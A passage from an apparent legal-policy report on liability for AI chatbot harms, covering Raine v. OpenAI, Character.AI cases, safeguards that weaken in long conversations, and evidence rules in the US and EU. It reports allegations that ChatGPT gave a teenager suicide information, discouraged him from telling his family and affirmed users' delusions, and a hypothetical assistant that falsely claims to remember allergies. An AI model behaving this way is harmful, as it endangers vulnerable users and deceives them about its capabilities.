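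That distinction could lead later lawsuits to focus on surface mitigation. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but if a lawyer argues that a model flatters its users too much, the company can reply that flattery is expression. Deep safety work changes what a model tends to say, so a company accused of neglecting it can more easily make the same reply.

The parties settled in January 2026, before any court decided whether the design was defective or whether a different one would have saved Setzer. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling established. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a significant change, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The second reading seems safer, because Conway ruled on untested allegations and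 other judges don't have to follow her.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he started using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note.

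The Raines claim that the design fails both of California's tests, that OpenAI did not warn of the danger, and that it was negligent. Much of their case concerns OpenAI's written rules for its models. In 2022, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it took self-harm off the list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. The Raines also blame the model's memory, flattery and human-like manner for making their son dependent on it, and allege that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to meet GPT-4o's launch date.

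Their main alternative is the old refusal rule and a system that automatically ends dangerous conversations. They point out that OpenAI still used firm refusals for requests involving copyrighted material. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations.

This alternative is a shrewd choice because the Raines can point to OpenAI's own earlier rule and software, and OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that either was infeasible. In the drug example, by contrast, the patient's lawyer had to find a rival with a better filter.

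OpenAI could still argue that neither alternative was safer. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. Abruptly refusing to talk to someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may also do harm. The Raines cite a letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell such users it is not human and refer them to a trusted person or a crisis line, which is not quite the same as ending the conversation.

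OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It said that Adam had risk factors before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had referred him to help more than 100 times, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the Raines quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

### OpenAI's state-of-the-art defense

OpenAI has also pleaded state of the art. The defense is one of fifteen listed in Forbes' *Analysis Of The Legal Defense Strategies Being Used By AI Makers*, a column by the AI commentator Lance Eliot. The others include lack of causation, misuse, free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Eliot expects AI companies to argue that their safeguards were the best anyone knew of at the time, and that safeguards invented later should not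 count against them.

The plea is weak evidence of how heavily OpenAI will rely on the defense, because defendants commonly list every defense they might want. The court had not ruled on it by early 2026, when Mondaq reported no decision yet on duty, defect or causation. In February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Raine* is still pending.

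The state-of-the-art defense would probably help OpenAI least against the claim about the rule it deleted. The defense doesn't work under California's consumer-expectations test, and under the state's other design-defect test, OpenAI has to justify its design against alternatives, including its own earlier design. The state of the art matters more to the claim about warnings, because that claim depends on what OpenAI knew or could have known.

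OpenAI has made a different argument about knowledge in Florida, where a woman sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Its argument about knowledge concerns what it could know about one user rather than the limits of science. It resembles the argument that the English court rejected in the blood case, since a developer may know that some users plan violence without knowing which ones. But whether a company has a duty to warn about a customer's crimes is a separate question in American law.

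### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company wrote that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules.

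Test results that OpenAI had published earlier that month fit this description. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

For any injury after that date, the weakness is a known risk. OpenAI could hardly tell a California jury that the danger was unknowable, and in Europe the development-risk defense would fail. The statement is weaker evidence about Adam's death, which happened four months earlier. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time" but did not say when. The Raines infer that it found the weakness either while testing GPT-4o or in the months after launch.

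The Raines also call the weakness in long conversations a "distraction". They say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, so length can't be the full explanation. They also have a tactical reason to play it down. If the model failed because safety training fades in a way that nobody can reliably prevent, OpenAI can argue that no better design was available. Blaming the failure on a rule that OpenAI deleted avoids this problem, because keeping the rule is an obvious better design. The Raines still rely on the weakness in their negligence and warning claims, where what OpenAI knew matters more than whether it could fix the problem.

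A better filter, run as a separate program that reads the whole conversation, could address a good part of the problem. It would not depend on the chatbot's own training, so it need not weaken when the chatbot does. It could count flagged messages over several days, then bring in a person or end the conversation. The old refusal rule might be less reliable than the Raines think, because a rule learned in training could weaken along with the rest of the model's safety training.

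Filters also make mistakes. If 1,000 of a chatbot's million users are in danger, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people in danger and 9,990 who are not. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the company responds by showing a message about a crisis line, but not if it calls users' parents or closes their accounts.

A suicide filter's larger limitation is that it catches only conversations about suicide. If long conversations weaken safety training in general, the model may also give worse medical advice or go along with a delusion, and each failure would need its own filter. Training the model on long conversations could help with several of these failures. Finding out why length matters would be deep safety work, and it might lead to a fix that also works in conversations unlike any in the training data. The Raines quote OpenAI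 as saying that it was researching how to keep the model's behavior robust, but a court can't compare GPT-4o with a design that doesn't exist yet.

### Delusions and violence

Some newer lawsuits describe failures that a filter would struggle to catch. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over the behavior of her former boyfriend, an entrepreneur. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, which OpenAI designed "to never say no", convinced him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. It also alleges that he then used ChatGPT to harass her, and that OpenAI's safety systems had deactivated his account but staff restored it.

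One alternative in her case is to keep the account closed. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep it locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This was an emergency measure, not a finding that GPT-4o was defective. A judge can order such a measure quickly and easily check that the company has complied.

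The other alternative, which no judge could order OpenAI to achieve by 6 May, is a model that disagrees with people when they are wrong. A man who describes an imaginary cure uses much the same words as a real inventor, so there may be nothing for a filter to block until he starts harassing people. The model has to assess whether his claim is plausible and tell him if it isn't, even if that disappoints him.

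A chatbot may also endanger someone who never uses it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate and his own have sued OpenAI, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A warning on his screen would have done little to protect her.

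In June 2026, Kristie Carrier also sued OpenAI, over the death of her daughter Alice. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same seven kinds of claim as the Raines' complaint. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What the alternatives would change

The table sorts the changes that these plaintiffs have proposed or that follow from the defects they allege. The classifications are judgments about how each change would work.

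| Change | Type | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and parental consent | Surface | None; they limit who can use it |
| Crisis detection and alerts | Surface | None, if a separate program does the detecting |
| Ending a conversation | Surface | None, unless the model itself has to recognize when to stop |
| Warnings | Surface | None |
| Less human-like or flattering behavior | Partly surface, mostly deeper | Removing memory is simple; making the model less agreeable requires retraining |
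| Longer testing | Depends on the response | None until engineers act on the results |
| Delayed release | Depends on how the company uses the time | None by itself |

The Raines ask the court to order eight measures, including age verification, alerts to parents, warnings and quarterly audits. Although they blame flattery and human-like behavior for their son's dependence, they don't ask for a less flattering or less human-like model. Their request closest to a research problem is for self-harm refusals that "cannot be circumvented". No developer knows how to meet that request if it is read literally, since people keep finding ways around refusals.

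The Raines' list of remedies probably reflects what courts can handle. Lawyers prefer alternative designs that already exist, and a judge needs an order precise enough to enforce. Damages are less restrictive, because if OpenAI has to pay for deaths like Adam's, it will save money by preventing them in any way that works, including by changing how its models learn to please people. The consumer-expectations test doesn't require the Raines to propose an alternative design, so a verdict for them on that ground would reward deep safety work more than one would expect from their list.

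### What the companies changed

After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager seems distressed. It also set up a council on well-being and AI. These are surface measures, but the company says it is also training ChatGPT to recognize distress and calm conversations down. That work could go deeper if it carries over to situations outside the training examples.

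The Raines call the changes cosmetic. The parental controls are optional, and a Washington Post reporter bypassed them within minutes. The Raines say none of the council's eight members is an expert in suicide prevention. They also allege that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement.

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could relax most of the restrictions. A surface measure might lead to better work in roughly this way, since a company that loses customers to a crude restriction has a commercial reason to replace it. But Altman's post included no figures showing that the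 replacement was safe.

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 (Psychiatric Times, 2026). This is an unusually drastic surface mitigation for a company with so many young users. It leaves the characters unchanged for adults, and its success depends on how many children lie about their age.

There is little public evidence that any of these changes prevented harm. Useful evidence would include independent tests of long conversations before and after OpenAI's changes, or an estimate of how many minors still get past Character.AI's ban. The October lawsuits don't show whether the changes worked, because people can sue over conversations that took place before them. It is also unclear how far liability prompted the changes, since parents of alleged victims testified in the US Senate in September 2025 and legislators were proposing restrictions on chatbots at about the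 same time.

OpenAI's defenses suggest another reason to adopt visible safeguards. OpenAI pleads that some of the Raines' requests are moot, which Eliot explains to mean that a court need not order a safeguard the company has already adopted. A company that wants to use this argument has reason to adopt measures that resemble those in the complaint as closely as possible, and those are mostly surface measures.

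### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its cash shortage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, starting with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

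The company mainly blamed the cost of developing its product, so lawsuits were only part of the trouble. But its finances are an example of how a firm's limited assets can weaken liability. If the auction raised only Disney's $20 million, creditors owed $50 million would receive 40 cents on the dollar, and less after bankruptcy costs and any damages not yet included in the debts. Further injuries would reduce each creditor's share without costing the company anything more, so it would have little financial reason to pay for research that might prevent those injuries.

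State attorneys general have tried to protect users through the sale instead. Two days after the filing, a large group told the court that any sale must address the company's outstanding safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had barred minors from open-ended chats eleven months earlier, but the group's concerns still included child safety and age checks. Its notice warned bidders that they might have to pay for safety work as well as the platform, though it was not a formal objection.

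Injured people can also sue a startup's richer partners. Garcia sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, and Conway let the claims against it proceed. If courts hold large companies responsible for the startups they work with, those companies will have a reason to ask about safety before they sign a deal. Unlike the startups, they can also afford years of research.

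## Whether liability rewards or punishes finding out about risks

A developer that pays for safety research also creates a record of what it learned, which a jury may later see. Suppose a company hosts an AI assistant that people use to plan meals. In March, its researchers notice that in very long conversations the assistant loses access to what the user said at the start but claims to remember it. In June, a man who mentioned his peanut allergy several days earlier asks whether a satay recipe is safe for him. The assistant says it is, and he ends up in intensive care.

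### Four choices after a discovery

In March the company could have fixed the failure, published it, kept it private or stopped looking into it. The table shows where each choice would probably leave the company if someone sued over an injury in June. (Punitive damages are extra damages that punish especially bad conduct. European courts rarely award them.)

| Choice in March | EU development-risk defense | US negligence and warning claims | US punitive damages |
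|---|---|---|---|
| Fix it for allergies only | Uncertain for related failures | Evidence of care, but also of knowledge | Unlikely |
| Publish it without fixing it | Lost | Evidence of knowledge; users still need a warning | Possible |
| Keep it private | Disputed | Strong evidence of knowledge | Most likely |
| Stop looking | Lost if anyone could have found it | Depends on what a careful developer would have tested | Possible if the first result was alarming |

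The quick fix is a saved list of the user's allergies that the assistant rereads before every answer. It would probably have protected the man. But the assistant would still claim to remember other things, and it might suggest whole grapes to a woman who had said she was cooking for a two-year-old. If the child choked, her lawyer could use the March finding to help show that the company could have foreseen the accident. Choi explains that negligence law requires a developer to foresee only the general nature of an injury, not its precise manner.

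Publishing the finding would end the EU defense for later injuries, because anyone could then read about the failure. Rivals with hosted assistants that behave the same way would lose it too. In the United States, the paper would make the danger foreseeable for the whole industry, though it would also help the company deny that it had hidden anything. The paper would do little to warn users, since few of them read research papers.

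If the company kept quiet, the man's lawyers could still demand its internal documents, which would show that it knew of the danger and told nobody. American courts can award punitive damages for "reckless indifference" to other people's rights. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would also risk punitive damages by arguing that it released a dangerous model because it had no way to reduce the risk. Arguing that nobody can fix a known risk may therefore help a developer defend against a design claim but lead the jury to award higher damages.

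A company that never studied long conversations would have no such documents. The man would have to prove that a careful developer would have done the study and that doing it would have kept him safe. Canceling a study after the first odd result is riskier for the company than never starting one, because it leaves a record of the result and of the decision to ignore it.

### The advantage of not looking

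Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that the rational choice for a chemical manufacturer is often never to research whether its products are harmful. Someone who sues over a cancer needs scientific evidence that the product can cause it, and the manufacturer is usually best able to produce that evidence. A manufacturer can therefore generally avoid liability by doing no research. If it does test its products, it may supply the evidence a plaintiff needs, and courts don't reliably protect it even if its testing was exemplary.

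At the time, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. Government laboratories could not make up for the missing research. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years. These figures fit Wagner's theory, which blames the liability rules only in part, but they don't prove it, since a company may also skip tests because they cost money.

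The article distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. Basic toxicity tests, by contrast, are affordable, and Wagner thinks the law should make manufacturers responsible for them. For the meal planner, the basic test might be a few hundred week-long conversations about allergies, though no amount of testing could cover everything a user might say.

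Wagner also objects to Shavell's conclusion that strict liability leads firms to do the right amount of research. That conclusion assumes injured people can prove their cases without the firm's help. If they can't, a firm that stays ignorant avoids paying for the harm even under strict liability.

Wagner acknowledges that the argument is weaker for injuries that appear immediately, because their cause is usually easier to prove. The man with the peanut allergy has a chat log and a reaction that began within minutes. Slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are more like cancer in that they have many possible causes, and the developer holds the usage data that could distinguish between those causes.

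Liability may also penalize a company more for what it learns from deep safety work. Testing the assistant on peanuts shows only that the company knew about peanuts, while explaining why the assistant claims to remember things makes a whole class of accidents foreseeable, including the one with the grapes. This is one way research that exposes defects without curing them could leave a firm worse off, as it did in the economic model.

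### Asbestos and social media

Asbestos companies did some research and tried to control what became public. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The following year, a group of companies began funding animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on terms that let them decide what it could publish. The laboratory's director found tumors in mice in the 1940s. After the director died, the companies made sure the published report left out the cancer findings.

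Lawyers for injured workers obtained Simpson's papers in 1977. The papers made it much harder for the companies to argue that nobody had known of the danger, and they helped persuade juries to award punitive damages. A cautious executive could conclude from this either that a company should never hide the risks it finds or that it should avoid finding them.

Meta's experience is more recent and closer to AI. The company hired social scientists to study how its services affected people, and their work became evidence in 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Jury Has Spoken on Big Tech. Now It's US Lawmakers' Turn*, the trials revealed that employees had compared the platform to slot machines and drugs, and that 85% of the clinicians Meta surveyed said social media can be addictive. In one experiment, Meta randomly assigned people to stop using Facebook and Instagram, and their depression,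 anxiety and loneliness improved. On Wagner's account, injured people usually can't produce this kind of causal evidence themselves.

On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their services negligently and failed to warn users (Scientific American, *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*). It awarded a young woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, Meta also lost a $375 million verdict in New Mexico under the state's consumer protection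 law. Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear* (2026) discusses both cases.

A larger sum followed in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) puts the total at up to $18 billion. It also reports that a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October, but that case concerned what the company told users about privacy and hate speech.

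Although the Los Angeles verdict doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to Meta's research, other companies can see that lawyers found it useful. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes concern that firms will do less research on sensitive subjects or restrict access to their data.

It is hard to blame the verdicts for what Meta did, because the company began restricting its research teams after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021. Bad publicity may have been enough to cause it. Without a count of studies before and after March 2026, the claim that the verdicts reduced research is plausible but unproven.

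Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse in AI than in older industries, because regulators can order carmakers and chemical companies to test products they would rather not test. California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt protocols for some catastrophic risks, but these requirements do not cover failures such as a meal planner not accounting for a user's allergies.

### Why ignorance is not safe either

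Avoiding research into risks would have given the asbestos companies only partial protection from liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker, even though the evidence suggested that none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected such workers. The court held the manufacturers to an expert's knowledge and a duty to test what they sold. Pennsylvania's highest court took a similar view of drugs in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

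For the meal planner, a jury could decide that any careful developer would have tested long conversations about allergies. Outsiders can also discover many AI failures just by using the product, which is rarely possible with a slow-acting chemical. If a blogger had described the forgotten allergies in April, the company's EU defense would have failed even if the company didn't know about the problem, and not knowing would have been a poor excuse in the United States. Outsiders are much less likely to find failures that show up only in usage logs or inside an unreleased model.

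The injured person still has to connect the missing test to the injury. Weil thinks this may be difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the requirement in other fields. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, the court let the carelessness count as evidence of causation because it had raised the chance of the kind of injury that followed. A court could treat a missing allergy test the same way, though this would be harder for a failure that nobody had reason to test for.

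Research can also help a developer defend itself. Ramakrishnan found no cases in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI states that GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", a claim it could not have made without running tests. But this defense gives developers a reason to run tests their models will pass and little reason to look for failures they can't fix.

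Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and argue that thorough documentation of risks reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and concluded that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also describe the opposite practice in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The evidence on documentation is encouraging, but it comes from an industry with inspectors and, in the United States, a legal cap on damages. We can infer less from it about a company that finds a defect it can't fix and has no inspector to satisfy.

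Punitive damages make it more expensive for a company to hide a risk it has discovered. The company can avoid them by acting on what it finds, but it may also be able to do so by not looking for risks. Strict liability would not remove this incentive, since evidence of bad conduct can still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability makes evidence of causation more costly to the company, because the injured person then has to prove little else. For example, a developer might release a model's weights instead of hosting the model, so that it has no logs linking the model to a cyberattack. Under negligence law, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find the release careless.

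Lawsuits may discourage future studies, but they also make the results of earlier ones public. Tech Policy Press points out that no legislature previously had access to the evidence about Meta.

### Secret findings under the EU defense

In the EU, the effect of a secret finding is less certain. The development-risk defense depends on what knowledge was accessible, not on what the company knew, so a literal reading might let a company argue that its private discovery doesn't count. Mr Justice Burton gave this reading some support in the blood case when he suggested that research kept inside one company may be inaccessible. The European Court of Justice has not decided whether a company can use the defense for a defect it had already discovered.

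The literal reading has a serious weakness, because the company must show that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and its own researchers had discovered it by holding long conversations with the assistant and reading the answers. If they used only well-known methods, their success is good evidence that the defect was discoverable. It might even count against a rival whose assistant had the same defect, although the rival had never seen the result. The defense also exists to encourage innovation despite unknown dangers, which is a poor reason to excuse a company that knew about the defect.

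The company's argument would be stronger if finding the defect had required a secret method, such as an interpretability tool that no other laboratory had. A rival could then fairly argue that public knowledge would not have revealed the defect. The company that owned the tool could argue the same, but a court would probably be reluctant to let it benefit from its own secrecy. The argument still gives companies a small incentive not to publish deep safety work, because no one could use it once both the method and the result were public.

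Even if the company won on the defense, it might still face a negligence claim, because the directive leaves national negligence law in place. The man could use the March finding to prove that the company was careless. He would be unlikely to receive punitive damages, so a European court would have less power than an American one to make hiding a risk more expensive than disclosing it.

### Protecting research and the people it concerns

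American evidence law already protects some safety improvements. In federal court, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule lets a company fix a danger without appearing to admit fault. If the company adds its list of allergies in July, the man's lawyer can't present the list as proof that the assistant was defective in June, so the man loses some easy evidence that a safer design was possible.

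The protection is weak for a hosted model. A developer that updates its assistant every week makes each fix after some injuries and before others, and the rule keeps out evidence of the fix only in cases about the earlier injuries. If the developer disputes that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff's lawyer can use the later fix to show that it was, so a state-of-the-art defense may let the evidence in. California's courts don't apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of one repair from a jury.

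The federal rule also generally protects the repair but not the research that led to it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer had run after a crash, because a test is not a repair. A court would probably also allow evidence of a developer's investigation into why its assistant forgets allergies.

A company could instead have its lawyers direct the research and claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers and, to a lesser extent, documents prepared for litigation. This would keep some damaging documents from the injured person, but not the underlying facts. An engineer would still have to say, if asked, whether the assistant forgets allergies. Courts may also reject the privilege claim if the company would have done the work anyway. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital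 One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach for roughly that reason.

Privilege is a poor way to encourage research because it depends on secrecy. A company that publishes a report loses the protection, and may also lose it by sharing the report widely among its own engineers. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), who studied how firms respond to data breaches, found that lawyers trying to preserve privilege often discouraged investigators from writing reports or recommending improvements. If AI companies did the same, the people who could fix an assistant might never learn why it failed.

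Aviation offers a more open model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and others can report mistakes. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protects individuals from the regulator but doesn't protect an airline from lawsuits. The rule for crash investigations is closer to what an AI developer would want. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a damages trial, but they can use its factual findings.

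Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could report the forgotten allergies to an independent safety body, and courts could not admit the report as evidence. The man could still prove his case with chat logs, tests and testimony. But he would lose perhaps the clearest record of what the company knew and when, which would matter most if he sought punitive damages. In return, other developers might learn of the failure before their own users were hurt. Legislators could limit the loss of evidence by withdrawing the protection from a company that reported a danger but did not act on it.

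Requiring companies to disclose what they find takes nothing from injured people, but on its own it can reward ignorance. American law requires chemical manufacturers to include any safety test results they have in the notices they give the government about new products. According to Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), only about 17% of these notices contained any safety information on long-term effects, and a manufacturer that knew of no dangers because it had never looked was likely to avoid regulation. Wagner therefore proposed liability rules that would also make companies investigate harms they have deliberately not studied.

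Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or did not hire credible outsiders to look for such risks. It would be difficult to decide how much investigation is enough. A fixed list of tests would be easy to enforce but would mostly find the failures those tests were designed to catch. A broader duty to investigate would require independent experts to judge whether the developer had made a serious effort. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the outside evaluators used to work at the leading AI companies, and that they need those companies' permission to examine their models.

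## How safety work is proved in court

A developer that has done good safety work may have to prove it to a judge or jury years later, using whatever records survive. The rules of evidence determine who must produce those records and what a court may assume if they are missing, so they affect which safety work brings legal protection.

Suppose a company launches an AI assistant for household cleaning in Belgium in 2027. Before launch, it asks its model 2,000 dangerous questions about household chemicals, and the model refuses or gives a warning every time. The design team then makes the assistant friendlier by having it start every answer with "Sure, here's how!" A woman who has just poured bleach down her shower drain asks about adding descaler. The assistant tells her how much to use, and the chlorine gas injures her lungs.

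### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The woman has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, which people often struggled to do under the 1985 directive. The *EU Product Liability Directive*, in the text Parliament approved in March 2024, cites the difficulty of gathering evidence about increasingly complex products as a reason for the reform.

Under Article 9, she first has to present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. Her chat history and hospital records would probably be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can make the company present the material in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a million lines of test logs. The company can also request evidence from her, such as the rest of the conversation.

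Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The company can rebut each presumption, usually with its own records. The first three columns below follow the European Union's rules, except that the directive does not specify which records are sufficient. The last column is this report's own assessment.

| What the woman can show | What the court presumes | Records that could help the company | What they leave open |
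|---|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | An account of what it searched and handed over | Complete files may describe a dangerous product |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Audits and technical documents | The rule may require very little |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | Logs showing that someone had tampered with the product | A rare failure is still a failure |
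| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of the defect | Causal link | Logs pointing to another cause | The defect itself |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Tests close to what happened, or an explanation of it | Average results may not apply to this conversation |

Disclosure failures range from a late document to a missing safety report, and the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* points out that nobody yet knows how serious one must be before a court presumes a defect. Article 9 also covers only evidence that the company has, which may matter more for incentives. A company that never tested its assistant has no test results to withhold, so the first presumption penalizes hiding research but not failing to do it.

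The presumption for difficult cases partly fills this gap. Chambers' *Defective by Design* predicts that courts will decide case by case when proof is too difficult, taking into account how complex the product and its technology are. If nobody can explain why the assistant recommended descaler, the woman has a good argument that proof is too difficult. If the court agrees, she needs to show only that a defect is likely. A company with no tests and no explanation would have little to say in reply.

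In a European court, deep safety work would probably help a developer most at this point. A company that understands its model may be able to show that the answer had another cause, such as a change someone made to the app. But its explanation could also prove the woman's case, for example by showing that the cheerful opening had made the model less cautious.

The 2,000 successful tests help the company less than they seem to. A model with a true failure rate of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them, so the tests can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a million similar questions a year would produce 1,500 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what people ask and that the company tested the product it sold. The second assumption is false, because the company added the new opening after the tests.

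### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act could supply some of the mandatory safety rules that Article 10 refers to, but many of its duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to give companies more time. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026), the rules for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, an injured person can't use a breach of those duties to establish a defect.

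Duties on the developers of general-purpose models already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July changes did not suspend them. But these duties may be of little use to the woman, because Article 10 requires the broken rule to be one that protects against the kind of harm she suffered. A duty to assess whether a model could help build a biological weapon, for example, has little to do with harm involving a shower drain.

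The AI Act presumes that companies comply if they follow harmonized standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. This presumption is of little use yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for AI. That standard covers quality management, or how a company organizes its work, and doesn't directly test how a model behaves. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the Code of Practice for these models, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonized standard creates the presumption.

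Even that presumption concerns the AI Act, not liability, and courts do not presume that a product is safe because it follows every rule. Compliance records therefore protect a company mainly from losing on a technicality. Future standards may also do little to encourage deep safety work, because the Commission told the standards bodies to treat accepted good practice as the state of the art.

### Discovery and experts in the United States

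In an American federal court, the woman's lawyers could usually demand documents without first presenting evidence, as long as her complaint described a plausible claim. They could request any unprivileged material that was relevant and proportionate to the case, and they could question the company's engineers under oath. They would be more likely than a Belgian lawyer to find the email in which someone suggested retesting the friendlier version.

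The federal penalty for missing records, however, is narrower than the one in Article 10, which does not mention intent. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

American cases also depend heavily on experts hired by each side. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families argued that a nausea drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the expert's testimony. Judges may consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts in the field have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether scientists generally accept it. A lower court then excluded the families' experts, partly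 because their opinions did not come from research done independently of the lawsuit. Many state courts use similar tests, though some put more weight on general acceptance.

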